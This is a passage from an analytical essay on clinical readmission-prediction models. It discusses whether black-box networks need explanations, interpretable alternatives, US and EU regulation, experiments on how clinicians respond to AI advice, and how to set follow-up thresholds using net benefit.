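Durán and Jongsma (2021) reach a similar view in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, based on a problem with explanations. If a hospital adds a second program to explain its network, staff need grounds for believing that the program describes the network correctly. An attractive chart doesn't provide those grounds. If the second program is also too complex to follow, staff have the same problem with it that they had with the network.

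They propose judging a model without examining its internal workings, using four kinds of evidence: tests against known answers and real data, checks that the results don't come from a quirk of the model, its record of success and failure in use, and expert judgment. In their example, a program calculates chemotherapy doses. Staff are justified in believing a dose is right because the program is reliable, even if they can't follow the calculation.

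The argument against explanations is weaker than it seems, because a hospital can test an explanation without understanding how it was made. It can remove the inputs listed in the explanation and run the network again. By Durán and Jongsma's own standard, an explanation method that passed such tests often enough would be trustworthy too, but current methods don't have that record. Durán and Jongsma are also inconsistent about transparency, since they first present reliability as not requiring it and later call it necessary but not sufficient.

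Grote objects that the four kinds of evidence are too vague to use, because nobody has said how accurate or robust a medical model must be. The formal definition is also weak, because it requires a reliable system to be right more often than an unreliable one that was merely lucky. A model could therefore qualify by slightly improving on a poor predecessor, but slightly outperforming LACE would hardly be enough reason for a doctor to trust a network. A hospital using this approach has to set its own minimum standards for precision and calibration on its own patients.

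### Believing a score and acting on it

Durán and Jongsma don't claim that reliability is enough to justify a medical decision. They describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. To keep the baby safe, some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups can accept the prediction and still disagree about what to do.

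A doctor can't decide what to do from a 32% risk of readmission alone. One doctor might keep the patient another day, while another might send her home with a nurse's visit booked for the next morning. The choice also depends on what each option can achieve, what it costs and what the patient wants.

Durán and Jongsma want doctors to stay involved in the decision. They think a doctor can be responsible for using a model she doesn't fully understand, since doctors already answer for their use of MRI scanners. They also think a doctor should be able to explain the treatment options to a patient, but needn't be able to explain the algorithm. Grote similarly thinks patients should get general information about a model from a consent form or their doctor, because interpreting charts and statistics would burden them too much.

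In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of these arguments convincing but "still see reasons for fear". One reason for caution is that clinicians on a busy ward will find it hard to separate believing a prediction from acting on it. If a hospital's software orders a home visit for every score above 30%, clinicians may never deliberate as Durán and Jongsma require.

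### What a drug trial measures

The comparison with drugs doesn't hold for most readmission models, because researchers test the two differently. In a drug trial, researchers compare how many patients recover with and without the drug. In a typical readmission study, they compare the model's predictions with what happened to past patients. This shows whether the model was accurate, but not whether using it helps patients, since the predictions didn't change anyone's care.

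NYUTron's test on new patients, for example, is good evidence that it can rank them by risk of readmission. It doesn't show that the ranking kept any patient out of the hospital. The equivalent of a drug trial would randomly assign patients to follow-up guided by the score or to usual care, then count readmissions, deaths and other outcomes in each group. Under London's position, which Grote praises for looking beyond predictive accuracy to outcomes for patients, a hospital therefore needs much more than a good AUROC.

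Results from drug trials also transfer more easily than results from tests of a model. Grote notes that researchers often expect a drug to work about as well outside a trial if the trial included all the relevant groups of patients, although philosophers dispute how far this holds. But a model can fail at another hospital in the same city. He cites a network for detecting diabetic eye disease that did better than specialists during development, but couldn't grade many of the images from a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting.

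Unlike a pill's chemistry, a readmission model's inputs change when a hospital changes its diagnosis codes. Even NYUTron did better with local training. A trial of a readmission model would therefore support using the version tested at hospitals with similar records and follow-up care. A hospital would need to check the model again after a major change to the model, the records or the follow-up care.

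### The case for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that hospitals, courts and others should use interpretable models instead of black boxes. She objects to post-hoc explanations partly on logical grounds. An explanation that matched the original model completely could replace it, and any other explanation must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation agrees with the network for 90% of patients, it is wrong for the other 10%, and a doctor can't tell which group a given patient is in.

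Her other main claim is that there is often no sacrifice in accuracy. She finds that complex and simple models differ little in performance when the data are structured, the variables have natural meanings and the data have been carefully prepared. In a project she worked on to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Performance improved more when the researchers could see what a model had learned, find errors in the data and prepare the data again.

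The readmission results fit this claim well when the record is a table. Caruana and colleagues' additive model practically matched boosted trees, and in the Japanese study LASSO regression beat the deep network. There is less evidence for doctors' notes, which have no ready-made columns with natural meanings. NYUTron did better than the items in LACE, but that comparison doesn't show whether a readable model with variables taken from the notes could have matched it.

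Readable models also make it easier to combine a score with facts that the model doesn't have. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It doesn't take the seriousness of the current crime into account, and judges may not know this. A discharge nurse could face the same problem when she learns that a patient's daughter has moved in to help. If the model is a regression, she can see that it has no variable for help at home and lower her own estimate of the risk. But a network that uses notes may already have used a sentence about the daughter, and the nurse would then count the same fact twice.

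Rudin also warns about data entry errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 items, and if staff mistype 1% of them, over half of the forms will contain an error. By the same calculation, only about 4% of LACE totals would contain one. This is a reason to prefer short models, but readable models can also be long. Caruana and colleagues' model used thousands of variables, so it was as exposed to wrong entries as many black boxes are. Its advantage is that once staff find an error, they can see how it affected the prediction.

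She makes two proposals for regulation. The stricter one would forbid using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model with the same level of performance exists. This rule would need to define "same". In the Japanese study, gradient boosting outperformed LASSO regression by a margin unlikely to be due to chance, but it found only about two more readmissions per 1,000 discharges.

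The milder proposal would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A hospital can apply this proposal without a law by asking the seller for the results of a penalized regression and an additive model trained on the same patients and variables. If the seller has never built these models, the hospital has no basis for believing that it must give up interpretability to get accuracy.

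### Doubts about simplicity

Grote is sympathetic to interpretable models but doubts that the simplest ones can replace deep networks everywhere. He distinguishes strong interpretability, as in a regression or a small decision tree, from moderate interpretability, as in a deep network with some readable parts built in. He thinks a regression is unlikely to be an equal substitute for a network that performs extremely well.

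Grote's main example of the moderate kind is a network that looks for breast cancer in mammograms by comparing each image with typical examples it has learned. Radiologists reached an AUROC of 0.91, and the network scored about 0.07 lower. Grote points out that nobody knows how it compares with an unrestricted network, or whether its explanations reduce errors in practice. He also asks whether an attention map built into a network is really more faithful than one added afterward. The same question applies to RETAIN, because its attention weights come from networks that people can't interpret.

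Much of Grote's doubt about simple models comes from medical imaging, where deep networks have a large and well-established lead. They have no comparable lead in predicting readmission from codes and test results, so his doubt applies less there. It applies more to predictions from notes and perhaps from very long records.

He still prefers interpretable designs when the choice is between a model that does brilliantly under some conditions but can fail badly and a less impressive but stable one. He thinks that limiting a model's form may make it more stable in new settings. As described earlier, HARNESS outperformed XGBoost on later patients, and the simpler methods outperformed deep networks on outside databases. Both results fit his view, but neither shows that readability was the cause. A hospital can measure stability directly by testing each model on later patients.

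### When a less accurate model could help more

Patients benefit from a more accurate network only if staff act on its predictions. Doctors may ignore a score they don't understand, particularly after they have seen it be wrong. They might also find a useful action sooner with a model whose reasoning they can follow. Such a model could therefore prevent more readmissions than the network, even if it is less accurate.

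The table shows how large this effect would have to be, using the earlier estimates for 1,000 discharges and the same rate of false alerts for both models. It assumes that follow-up guided by the more accurate model prevents 20% of the readmissions the model finds, and gives the success rate that follow-up guided by the less accurate model would need to prevent as many.

| AUROCs compared | Found by the less accurate model | Found by the more accurate model | Success rate the less accurate model needs |
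|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.77 | 38 | 53 | 28% |
| 0.755 and 0.764 | 49 | 51 | 21% |

With the larger gap, readable reasons would have to make follow-up 40% more effective than it was with the network, which is a lot to expect from a list of risk factors. With the smaller gap, an improvement of about 4% would be enough. The case for a less accurate model is therefore strongest when the loss of accuracy is small, and the fair comparisons suggest that the loss is usually small for structured data.

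A readable model may also lead doctors to worse decisions if they trust it too much, or if they treat the factors with the largest weights as causes and change the wrong thing. A hospital that picks the less accurate model on principle will miss some patients it could have found, so it needs evidence that having reasons makes up for missing those patients. Supporters of the more accurate model also need evidence that it improves care, because better predictions don't automatically do so.

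### False assurance

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that current explanation methods are unlikely to create trust, reveal how a model works or reduce bias in decisions about individual patients. It recommends thorough validation instead and cautions against requiring explanations. According to Cinà and colleagues, Ghassemi and her coauthors hold that explanations can be useful for studying a model's general behavior, but that a doctor often can't tell whether the explanation for one patient is sensible and falls back on intuition.

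Requiring explanations could make matters worse. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) point out in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* that, for black boxes, this in practice means requiring post-hoc explanations. A seller could then comply by adding a SHAP chart to an unchanged network, whether or not the chart helped anyone.

A true statement can give false assurance. *Beyond Explainability*, an essay by Hackstadt, a student at Santa Clara University, gives an example from IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. For a patient whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes, Watson recommended a drug meant only for cancers that had spread there. It cited a real study showing that the drug worked, but the study did not support giving it to this patient. A readmission display could mislead clinicians in the same way by highlighting a past heart failure admission,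 which predicts readmission in general, when the patient's present risk comes from a wound infection.

Hackstadt would put validation first and readable models second, and would use post-hoc explanations only to audit a model as a whole, never to explain a prediction to a patient. As an example of what such an audit might find, he notes that an early version of Epic's sepsis model relied partly on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as orders for diagnostic tests. An overall ranking of a readmission model's inputs could reveal a similar fault, such as reliance on bookings for planned chemotherapy.

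### The defense of explanations

Cinà and colleagues answer seven common criticisms of explanations and conclude that none is a good reason to give up on explanations. They agree that explanations can be wrong and that people misuse them, but they point out that researchers also misuse p-values, the standard measure of whether a result could be due to chance, and still use statistical testing. They would rather train users and improve the methods.

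The comparison with p-values makes these explanations seem more reliable than they are. SHAP and LIME can give different lists of reasons for the same prediction, whereas two statisticians who run the same test on the same data get the same p-value. Training can make doctors more cautious about such lists, but it can't help them determine which list is right.

Cinà and colleagues give a stronger reply to the drug comparison. Medicine already requires different levels of understanding for different tools. For example, only specialists may operate X-ray machines, because someone has to recognize and control the ways they can fail. Accepting some drugs without an explanation also doesn't make ignorance desirable. They think AI needs closer oversight than most treatments because it can spread quickly, lose accuracy when its inputs change and treat some groups of patients unfairly.

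They also argue that a hospital can have both explanation and validation. Trials are slow and expensive, and many fail. If an explanation shows before a trial that a model relies on something medically absurd, developers can fix or discard the model without involving patients. Once a model is in use, an explanation may show a doctor that it treats a worrying blood test as harmless, and the doctor's report could reveal a fault that affects many other patients.

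An explanation can help a doctor find a model's faults only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model made the prediction. Otherwise the doctor may report a fault the model doesn't have, or be reassured by a sensible reason the model didn't use. Cinà and colleagues concede that explanations can't replace validation and that the methods may not be mature enough for regulators to require them. They suggest letting developers use any method, provided the developers justify their choice. For a readmission model, that justification should include how predictions change when the inputs named in the explanation are removed from real records.

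### What the hospital does with the score

When a team uses the score only to choose which patients to call, a mistake does limited harm. A patient ranked too high gets an unnecessary call, and one ranked too low still gets the usual care. The nurse who calls can ask about breathlessness, drugs and transport to appointments to find out for herself what might bring the patient back. A model that gives no reasons is acceptable for this purpose if it has ranked the hospital's own recent patients well, including those in smaller groups, and someone has checked its inputs for leakage and bias.

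A doctor planning a discharge needs more than a risk score, but a list of attributions won't provide what is missing. *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, an editorial on recent research, warns that an attribution doesn't by itself identify a cause or an effective treatment. A high score can prompt the doctor to reassess the patient, but the doctor must find the reasons for changing the plan by examining the patient, reading the chart and talking with the patient.

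The risk is greatest when a hospital withdraws care from patients with low scores, for example by stopping nurse visits for everyone with a predicted risk below 10%. As in the asthma case, some of those patients may be at low risk because of the care they receive. Even if the model passed every test of accuracy on past patients, using it this way could still do harm. The hospital would need a trial or a careful study of the visits' effect to learn whether stopping them is safe.

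A record of accuracy justifies using a model only for the purpose the hospital tested it for. If the hospital tested a model for ranking patients to call and then starts using it to ration home care, the earlier evidence does not apply to the new use.

### Rules in the United States

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision support software from the definition of a medical device, which puts it outside the authority of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on it to diagnose or treat a patient.

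A LACE total should meet this condition easily, because a doctor can redo the sum. A network that displays only "32%" gives the doctor nothing to review. Adding a list of attributions doesn't solve this problem if the list is unfaithful, because the doctor is then reviewing something other than the basis of the prediction.

Failing the test does not make software illegal. If the software meets the general definition of a medical device, it remains one, and the FDA can require evidence that it is safe and effective, but that evidence need not include readable reasons. Babic and colleagues note that a substantial proportion of the AI devices the FDA had cleared or approved by 2021 used black-box models.

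The Cures Act also excludes software for the administrative support of a hospital, including some tools for managing population health. A model that only ranks patients for follow-up calls may fall under this exclusion. The same model is closer to medical decision support if the hospital uses it to advise doctors at the bedside to delay a discharge, so the intended use matters as much as the type of algorithm.

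In its 2022 guidance on decision support, the FDA asked developers to describe in plain language how an algorithm works, what data it was built on and how it performed in validation. According to Hackstadt, the agency exempted certain decision support tools from regulation on January 6, 2026, which he considers an ethical crisis. The FDA can use guidance to change which products it pursues, but it can't use guidance to remove the statute's condition about independent review. A seller who says a readmission model is exempt should be able to name the provision that covers it.

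From January 2025, a separate federal rule required suppliers of certified EHR software to give users information about the purpose, inputs, training data and test results of predictive models they supplied with it. The rule was written for products such as a readmission model supplied by Epic. It did not require reasons for an individual patient's score. In December 2025, the health department proposed dropping these requirements. A hospital can write the same list into its purchase contract, which would bind the seller even if the requirements are dropped.

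### Rules in the European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of "high-risk" systems to make them transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it properly, and to supply instructions that state each system's accuracy and known limits. Developers must also design these systems so that people can oversee them, which includes being able to disregard or override the output and being aware of the tendency to trust it too much. The Act does not require an interpretable model, so a developer could try to meet these requirements with a black box.

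A readmission model would most likely count as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs approval from an independent body. EU device rules generally require that approval for software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment. A tool that only schedules calls might not be a medical device. The duties for high-risk medical devices were originally due to apply from August 2, 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as August 2, 2028. Hospitals should confirm the date in force before they sign a contract that depends on it.

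The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. They can ask what part the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were. This right applies only to listed sensitive uses, not to a system that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. The list includes emergency patient triage and decisions by public authorities about who is eligible for essential services, including health care. Ranking patients for follow-up calls is probably not on the list, but a public authority's use of the same score to decide who qualifies for home care might be.

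The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people the right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing. A decision about which patients to call is not solely automated if a nurse reviews the model's ranking and actually makes the choice herself. Rudin criticizes the European approach because it calls for an explanation without specifying whether the explanation must be accurate, complete or faithful to the model.

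## Testing what clinicians do with scores and explanations

A hospital can test whether explanations help its clinicians by having them work through patient cases in three versions: the record alone, the record with a risk score, and the record with the score and an explanation of it. Comparing the first two versions gives the effect of the score, and comparing the last two gives the effect of the explanation. Without the second version, the hospital can't separate these effects.

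The test has to include some wrong advice. Suppose clinicians get a model's advice on whether each of 100 patients needs a home visit, and the advice is right for 80 patients and wrong for 20. For each patient, the clinicians either follow the advice or do the opposite. The table shows three invented results.

| Version | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Right decisions | Wrong advice rejected |
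|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 70% | 70% | 62 | 6 of 20 |
| Score with persuasive reasons | 80% | 80% | 68 | 4 of 20 |
| Score with informative reasons | 80% | 50% | 74 | 10 of 20 |

Persuasive reasons make clinicians accept more of the model's advice, whether it is right or wrong. Their decisions improve because most of the advice is right, but they catch fewer of the model's mistakes. If the model were right about only 40 patients, the same reasons would reduce the number of correct decisions from 46 to 44. Researchers therefore need to measure separately how often clinicians accept advice, make correct decisions and reject the model's errors. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found a benefit from explanations, but its cases contained only correct advice, so clinicians could have become more accurate just by agreeing more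 often.

Wrong advice is harder to define for readmission. A predicted risk of 32% isn't wrong just because the patient stays well. A tester can instead create a wrong score by adding an error to the patient's data, such as a diagnosis the patient never had, and running the model again. Clinicians then see an inflated score and could find the reason by checking the chart carefully.

Researchers can also plant errors in the explanations. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers kept the AI's suggested insulin dose but shuffled the facts and contributions listed beside it, without telling the doctors. It also helps to have planted errors checked before the experiment. For the sepsis experiment in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, other doctors tried out the cases beforehand and agreed with 93% of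 the researchers' "safe" and "unsafe" labels.

### Clinicians' own forecasts

The record-only version measures how well clinicians predict readmission without help. In the largest of these comparisons, *Man vs. Machine* (2021), Nguyen, Washington and colleagues asked 106 clinicians, nearly all of them doctors, at a public hospital in Dallas to rate patients' risk of readmission on a five-point scale on the day of discharge. The researchers then compared these ratings with predictions from a model that used 24 variables from the EHR. The clinicians did not see the model's predictions. The comparison covered 1,183 hospital stays, 246 of which led to a readmission. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

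| Forecast | AUROC | Patients flagged as high risk | Readmissions found | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.66 | 305 | 108 | 35% |
| Model | 0.66 | 664 | 185 | 28% |
| Both combined | 0.70 | 473 | 161 | 34% |

The model found more readmissions largely because its cut-off flagged more than half of the patients. The clinicians and the model ranked patients equally well, but agreed only 57% of the time on whether a patient was at high or low risk. They made different mistakes, so a regression combining their forecasts did better than either alone. The researchers apparently fitted and tested this regression on the same patients, so its score of 0.70 may be slightly too high.

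When clinicians named a social problem, mental illness or substance abuse as the most likely reason for a return, the model ranked patients slightly better than they did. Nguyen and colleagues had expected the clinicians to do better because they know about patients' lives outside the hospital. Clinicians' confidence mostly reflected how hard patients were to predict, and did little to identify cases where they would outperform the model. Their AUROC was 0.70 when they felt confident and 0.59 when they did not, while the model's fell from 0.70 to 0.62 across the same two groups.

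Smaller studies give mixed results. Miller, Nguyen and colleagues (2018), in *Clinicians can independently predict 30-day hospital readmissions*, collected forecasts for 359 patients at a teaching hospital. The AUROC was 0.69 for senior doctors, 0.64 for doctors in training, 0.63 for nurses and 0.62 for LACE, but these differences could be due to chance. LACE added information to the forecasts of the doctors in training, but not clearly to those of the senior doctors or nurses. The senior doctors were poorly calibrated, forecasting a readmission risk of about 35% on average when 22% of the patients returned.

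Knowing a patient for years may not help doctors much in predicting readmission. Walji, McIsaac and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting hospital readmission risk*, asked family doctors in Toronto to rate their own patients' risk after reading the discharge summary. The doctors scored 0.57 and LACE scored 0.65, again without a statistically significant difference. The study had only 32 readmissions, and the doctors were often unaware of recent emergency visits, which LACE counts.

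Nurses may notice things that doctors miss and that are not in the record. *Identification of patients at risk for 30-day readmission* (2021) combined staff judgments with an automated score for 371 older patients in hospitals run by Clalit, an Israeli health care organization. The score used information from before the admission. Adding the nurses' assessments improved the predictions more than adding the doctors' did. Decision trees based on the nurses' assessments moved 22% of the patients with low or medium scores into the high-risk group, compared with 9% for the doctors' assessments.

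The comparison most favorable to a deep network is also the smallest, with six doctors and 20 discharge summaries. Jiang and colleagues compared the doctors' predictions of readmission with NYUTron's. Of the 11 patients who were readmitted, NYUTron identified nine and the median doctor identified half. Both had a false alarm rate of one in nine.

The sample had 11 readmissions, so each readmitted patient changes the share found by 9 percentage points. The doctors had only the summaries and, unlike the clinicians in Dallas, had not met the patients. More than half of the sample had returned, compared with 11% of patients in NYUTron's later test on the wards, so doctors who went by their usual experience would have predicted too few readmissions. The summaries also came from the same period as NYUTron's training data, and it does better on notes from that period than on later ones. The result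 justifies a larger comparison, but it is not evidence that NYUTron predicts better than a doctor at the bedside.

The Dallas result suggests a way to use a model without explaining its scores. The doctor enters an estimate before seeing the score, and software combines the two. The estimate comes first because a doctor who has seen the score may move her estimate toward it, and the combination would then count the same information twice.

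### When doctors see the advice first

Most hospital software shows the score before the clinician decides. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, tested how much advice and explanations change decisions in that situation. Each of 86 intensive care doctors worked through 16 sepsis cases on a computer, prescribing fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure. Depending on the case, the doctor saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI system's doses, or the AI's doses with a list of the variables that had influenced them most.

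The AI's advice changed what the doctors prescribed, but adding reasons had no measurable further effect. Doctors who saw only the AI's dose differed from doctors without advice by an average of 90 ml of fluid per hour, and those who also saw its reasons differed by 85 ml per hour. For the blood pressure drug, the two differences were the same to two decimal places. Seeing the reasons didn't slow the doctors down.

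There is no agreed correct dose for these patients, so the experiment measured whether doctors accepted the advice, not whether their decisions improved. Nagendran and colleagues suggest several explanations for the result. The advice alone may have moved the doctors as far as they were willing to go, or a bare list of variables may not have persuaded them. Some doctors commented that the listed variables made no physiological sense.

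The experiment's data resemble those used to predict readmission, since the AI system was trained on intensive care records and its reasons referred to ordinary clinical variables. But the system suggested a specific dose, which a doctor can simply copy. Reasons might have more influence on how doctors use a readmission score, because the score doesn't specify an action.

*Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* studied a task closer to readmission prediction, using a model that recommended admitting or discharging patients. Adding explanations did not significantly change clinicians' satisfaction, trust or understanding. Less experienced clinicians found the model more helpful than experienced ones did, even without explanations. Clinicians who most wanted to know which factors had contributed found recommendations without explanations least helpful.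 An average over all clinicians can hide such differences, so explanations may still help some clinicians despite having no significant overall effect.

Studies of medical images have also found little extra benefit from explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight studies, about one in six, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a map of the image areas that had influenced the prediction. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. In an ultrasound study by Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), explanations brought no significant improvement beyond the AI's predictions, and some sonographers did worse with them. The explanations made sonographers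 more confident but not more reliant on the model.

These results apply only partly to readmission, because a doctor can judge a fact from the record more easily than a highlighted area on a scan. But the doctors in the sepsis study also saw named clinical facts, and those did not change their prescriptions.

### Wrong advice and over-reliance

Over-reliance means that a clinician follows advice they should have rejected. The best-known test of whether explanations prevent it is a randomized experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, published in JAMA in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, the participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The researchers assigned 226 of them to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone. Each clinician reviewed nine cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether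 the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Six of the cases came with AI predictions, according to PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024). Some of these predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased.

*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), a summary by Patient Safety Learning, reports that clinicians' accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher with a standard model and explanations than without AI. With a biased model it was 11.3 points lower, and explanations did not significantly reduce the drop. The 4.4-point gain includes the effect of the prediction itself, so it doesn't show how much the explanations contributed.

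The models in this experiment analyzed chest X-rays, and the explanations highlighted areas of the image. Clinicians might spot a faulty reason more easily in a list of diagnoses and drugs, but the experiment still undermines the claim that any kind of explanation protects them from a bad model. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour told Michigan Medicine that explanation tools need a lot more development.

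Nagendran and colleagues describe similar results from other tasks. In one study of 50 general practitioners, only 10% correctly disagreed with wrong advice about a skin problem. In another, explanations did not protect clinicians from deliberately poor advice on psychiatric drugs. In a non-medical experiment that may help explain these results, explanations made people follow the advice more, but good explanations had no more influence than poor ones. Participants may have found the presence of an explanation reassuring without judging its content.

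*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* asked ten clinicians to assess explanations from models that predicted whether COVID-19 patients needed a hospital bed or could stay at home. In a thesis from the same project, Orlowska reports that clinicians complied with 86% of the recommendations, although only half of the predictions were correct. If they followed correct and incorrect recommendations equally often, their decisions were no better than chance. The clinicians always had some form of explanation, so the figure doesn't show whether they would have complied less without one.

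Wrong advice also does harm without explanations, so most of this evidence shows that explanations fail to prevent over-reliance, not that they cause it. The evidence that explanations make over-reliance worse is more limited and varies by task. Advice also doesn't always change doctors' decisions. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, doctors treating simulated sepsis patients received a mix of safe and unsafe recommendations and changed their prescriptions in 46% of the trials.

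### Stated trust

Asking clinicians whether they like an explanation is easier than testing how it affects their decisions, but the two methods can give different results. After the sepsis experiment, Nagendran and colleagues asked the doctors how useful the explanations had been. The ratings were unrelated to how closely the doctors had followed the explained advice. A hospital that relied on a satisfaction survey could therefore buy a display that doesn't affect decisions, or reject one that does.

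*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant survey for a deep network that uses health records. The paper's LSTM predicted whether a patient on a ward would die or need intensive care within 24 hours. Thirty-nine nurses and doctors reviewed five cases, each with three kinds of explanation: attributions, counterfactuals, and rules that were enough to keep the predicted risk high. They rated how much they agreed that an explanation had increased their trust, from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement). The average ratings were 0.54 for attributions, 0.37 for counterfactuals and 0.30 for rules.

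The researchers also measured whether explanations changed clinicians' judgment. Before seeing any explanation, each clinician ranked the five facts that best indicated the patient was at high risk, and they could revise the ranking after each explanation. On average, they changed the position of 0.81 facts after attributions and 0.54 after counterfactuals, so most of the ranking stayed the same.

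Brown and colleagues recommend that hospitals use attributions as the main explanation. They found that clinicians preferred attributions, but did not show that attributions improve care. The survey did not ask for a treatment decision. It also could not test whether clinicians would detect a false alarm, because an expert had confirmed that all five patients appeared to be at high risk. The changed rankings could even mean that some clinicians mistook the network's correlations for medical findings.

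An explanation's format can also affect its ratings. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with occlusion, which removes an input and measures the change in the prediction. Members of the public and medical students said they trusted occlusion more and found it easier to understand. When the researchers took format into account, this advantage seemed to come mostly from a preference for text over charts. An experiment that compares a doctor's written explanation with a SHAP chart should therefore also present the SHAP results as sentences.

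### What clinicians want from reasons

Interviews show how clinicians expect to use explanations. In the focus groups of *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations*, staff compared the factors in a SHAP display with their medical knowledge to judge whether the prediction was credible. Cardiovascular staff interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* wanted a display that showed SHAP first as a quick overview and let clinicians open counterfactuals when a prediction seemed doubtful. Five of them said that trust would take a long time to build and that explanations could help build it but not replace continued use.

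Doctors and nurses may need different explanations. In Brown and colleagues' survey, doctors considered explanations more important after using them, while nurses' opinions did not change. The researchers think this is because nurses more often follow set protocols. They cite earlier work in which doctors wanted insight into the patient's condition and nurses wanted information they could act on directly. For a nurse making follow-up calls, a note that the patient has no transport to the clinic would be more useful than the largest SHAP value.

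The credibility check that staff describe can work when a model relies on something absurd. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care partly from visits by a priest. Its predictions could become wrong if the hospital's customs changed, even if the patients did not. Anyone who saw "priest's visit" near the top of the list would question the model. Jabbour's result suggests that a busy clinician may miss a less obvious fault, which supports Hackstadt's proposal to keep explanations for audits.

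Much of the work on readmission does not test clinicians' decisions. In *The Price of Explainability in Machine Learning Models for 100-Day Readmission Prediction*, clinicians judged whether SHAP's leading factors for heart failure patients made medical sense, but the study did not test whether the list would improve a discharge plan. *Thirty-Day Readmission Risk Stratification at Hospital Discharge* describes what nurses did for past patients, but the model's scores had not prompted those actions, so the study can't show how nurses would respond to the scores.

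*Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* recommends comparing the leading factors in correct and incorrect predictions, which a hospital can do before it involves any staff. It warns that these factors may overlap. If past admissions are the leading factor in both correct alerts and false alarms, a nurse can't use the list of factors to decide which alerts to ignore.

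## Turning a risk score into fewer readmissions

At Kaiser Permanente's 21 hospitals in Northern California, software calculated each patient's risk of readmission or death at 6 a.m. on the planned day of discharge. Patients with a risk of at least 25% were enrolled in the Transitions Program automatically, so enrollment did not depend on a doctor accepting the score. A case manager visited the patient at the bedside, phoned within 24 to 48 hours of the return home to review the discharge instructions, and arranged a visit to the patient's own doctor within a few days. The calls continued weekly for 30 days. Patients with a risk of 45% or more, or with no social support, got a call every other day in the first week (Marafino, Schuler and colleagues, 2020, *A Causal Machine Learning Framework for Predicting Preventable Hospital Readmissions*).

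Kaiser's score came too late to help plan the discharge, but a hospital could add an earlier one for that purpose. Zhao, Yoo and Naqvi (2021), in *Early Prediction of Unplanned 30-Day Hospital Readmission*, used only data from the first 24 hours of the stay and the year before admission. Their gradient boosting model reached an AUROC of 0.742 on records from 96,550 patients at 205 hospitals.

### Capacity and the threshold

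Kaiser's 25% threshold selected 19.5% of discharges, or about 40,000 patients a year. NYUTron, the New York network that uses discharge notes, ran with a much lower threshold in its live test. It caught 82% of readmissions, but Jiang and colleagues report that only 20.6% of its alerts were correct. Those figures imply about 13,000 alerts in four months, or 45% of all discharges. A team that could call 50 patients a day would have had about 110 on its list each day. Raising the threshold would have shortened the list but also lowered the share of readmissions caught.

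Capacity limits how many patients staff can follow up, but it doesn't show whether each follow-up is worth its cost. In money terms, it is worth it when

risk × share of readmissions prevented × cost of a readmission > cost of follow-up

Suppose a readmission costs $16,000, and a follow-up program costs $320 per patient and prevents 20% of the readmissions its patients would otherwise have. The program breaks even for patients whose readmission risk is 320 / (0.20 × 16,000), or 10%. If it prevents only 8% of readmissions, the break-even risk is 25%. The right threshold therefore depends on how well the program works, which a risk model can't predict.

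Net benefit uses this threshold, t, to score a model or a policy:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

Here n is the number of patients, TP is the number selected who would return without follow-up, and FP is the number selected who would not. The last fraction is the harm of a false alert divided by the benefit of a correct one. At a threshold of 10% it is 1/9, so nine false alerts cancel out the benefit of one correct alert.

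The table applies the formula to the 1,000 patients from the earlier example of the AUROC's limits. Of these, 600 have a 4% risk, 300 have an 18% risk and 100 have a 52% risk.

| Patients followed up | Would return | Would not | Net benefit, t = 10% | Money saved | Net benefit, t = 25% | Money saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 at highest risk | 52 | 48 | 0.047 | $134,400 | 0.036 | $34,560 |
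| 400 at medium or highest risk | 106 | 294 | 0.073 | $211,200 | 0.008 | $7,680 |
| All 1,000 | 130 | 870 | 0.033 | $96,000 | −0.160 | −$153,600 |

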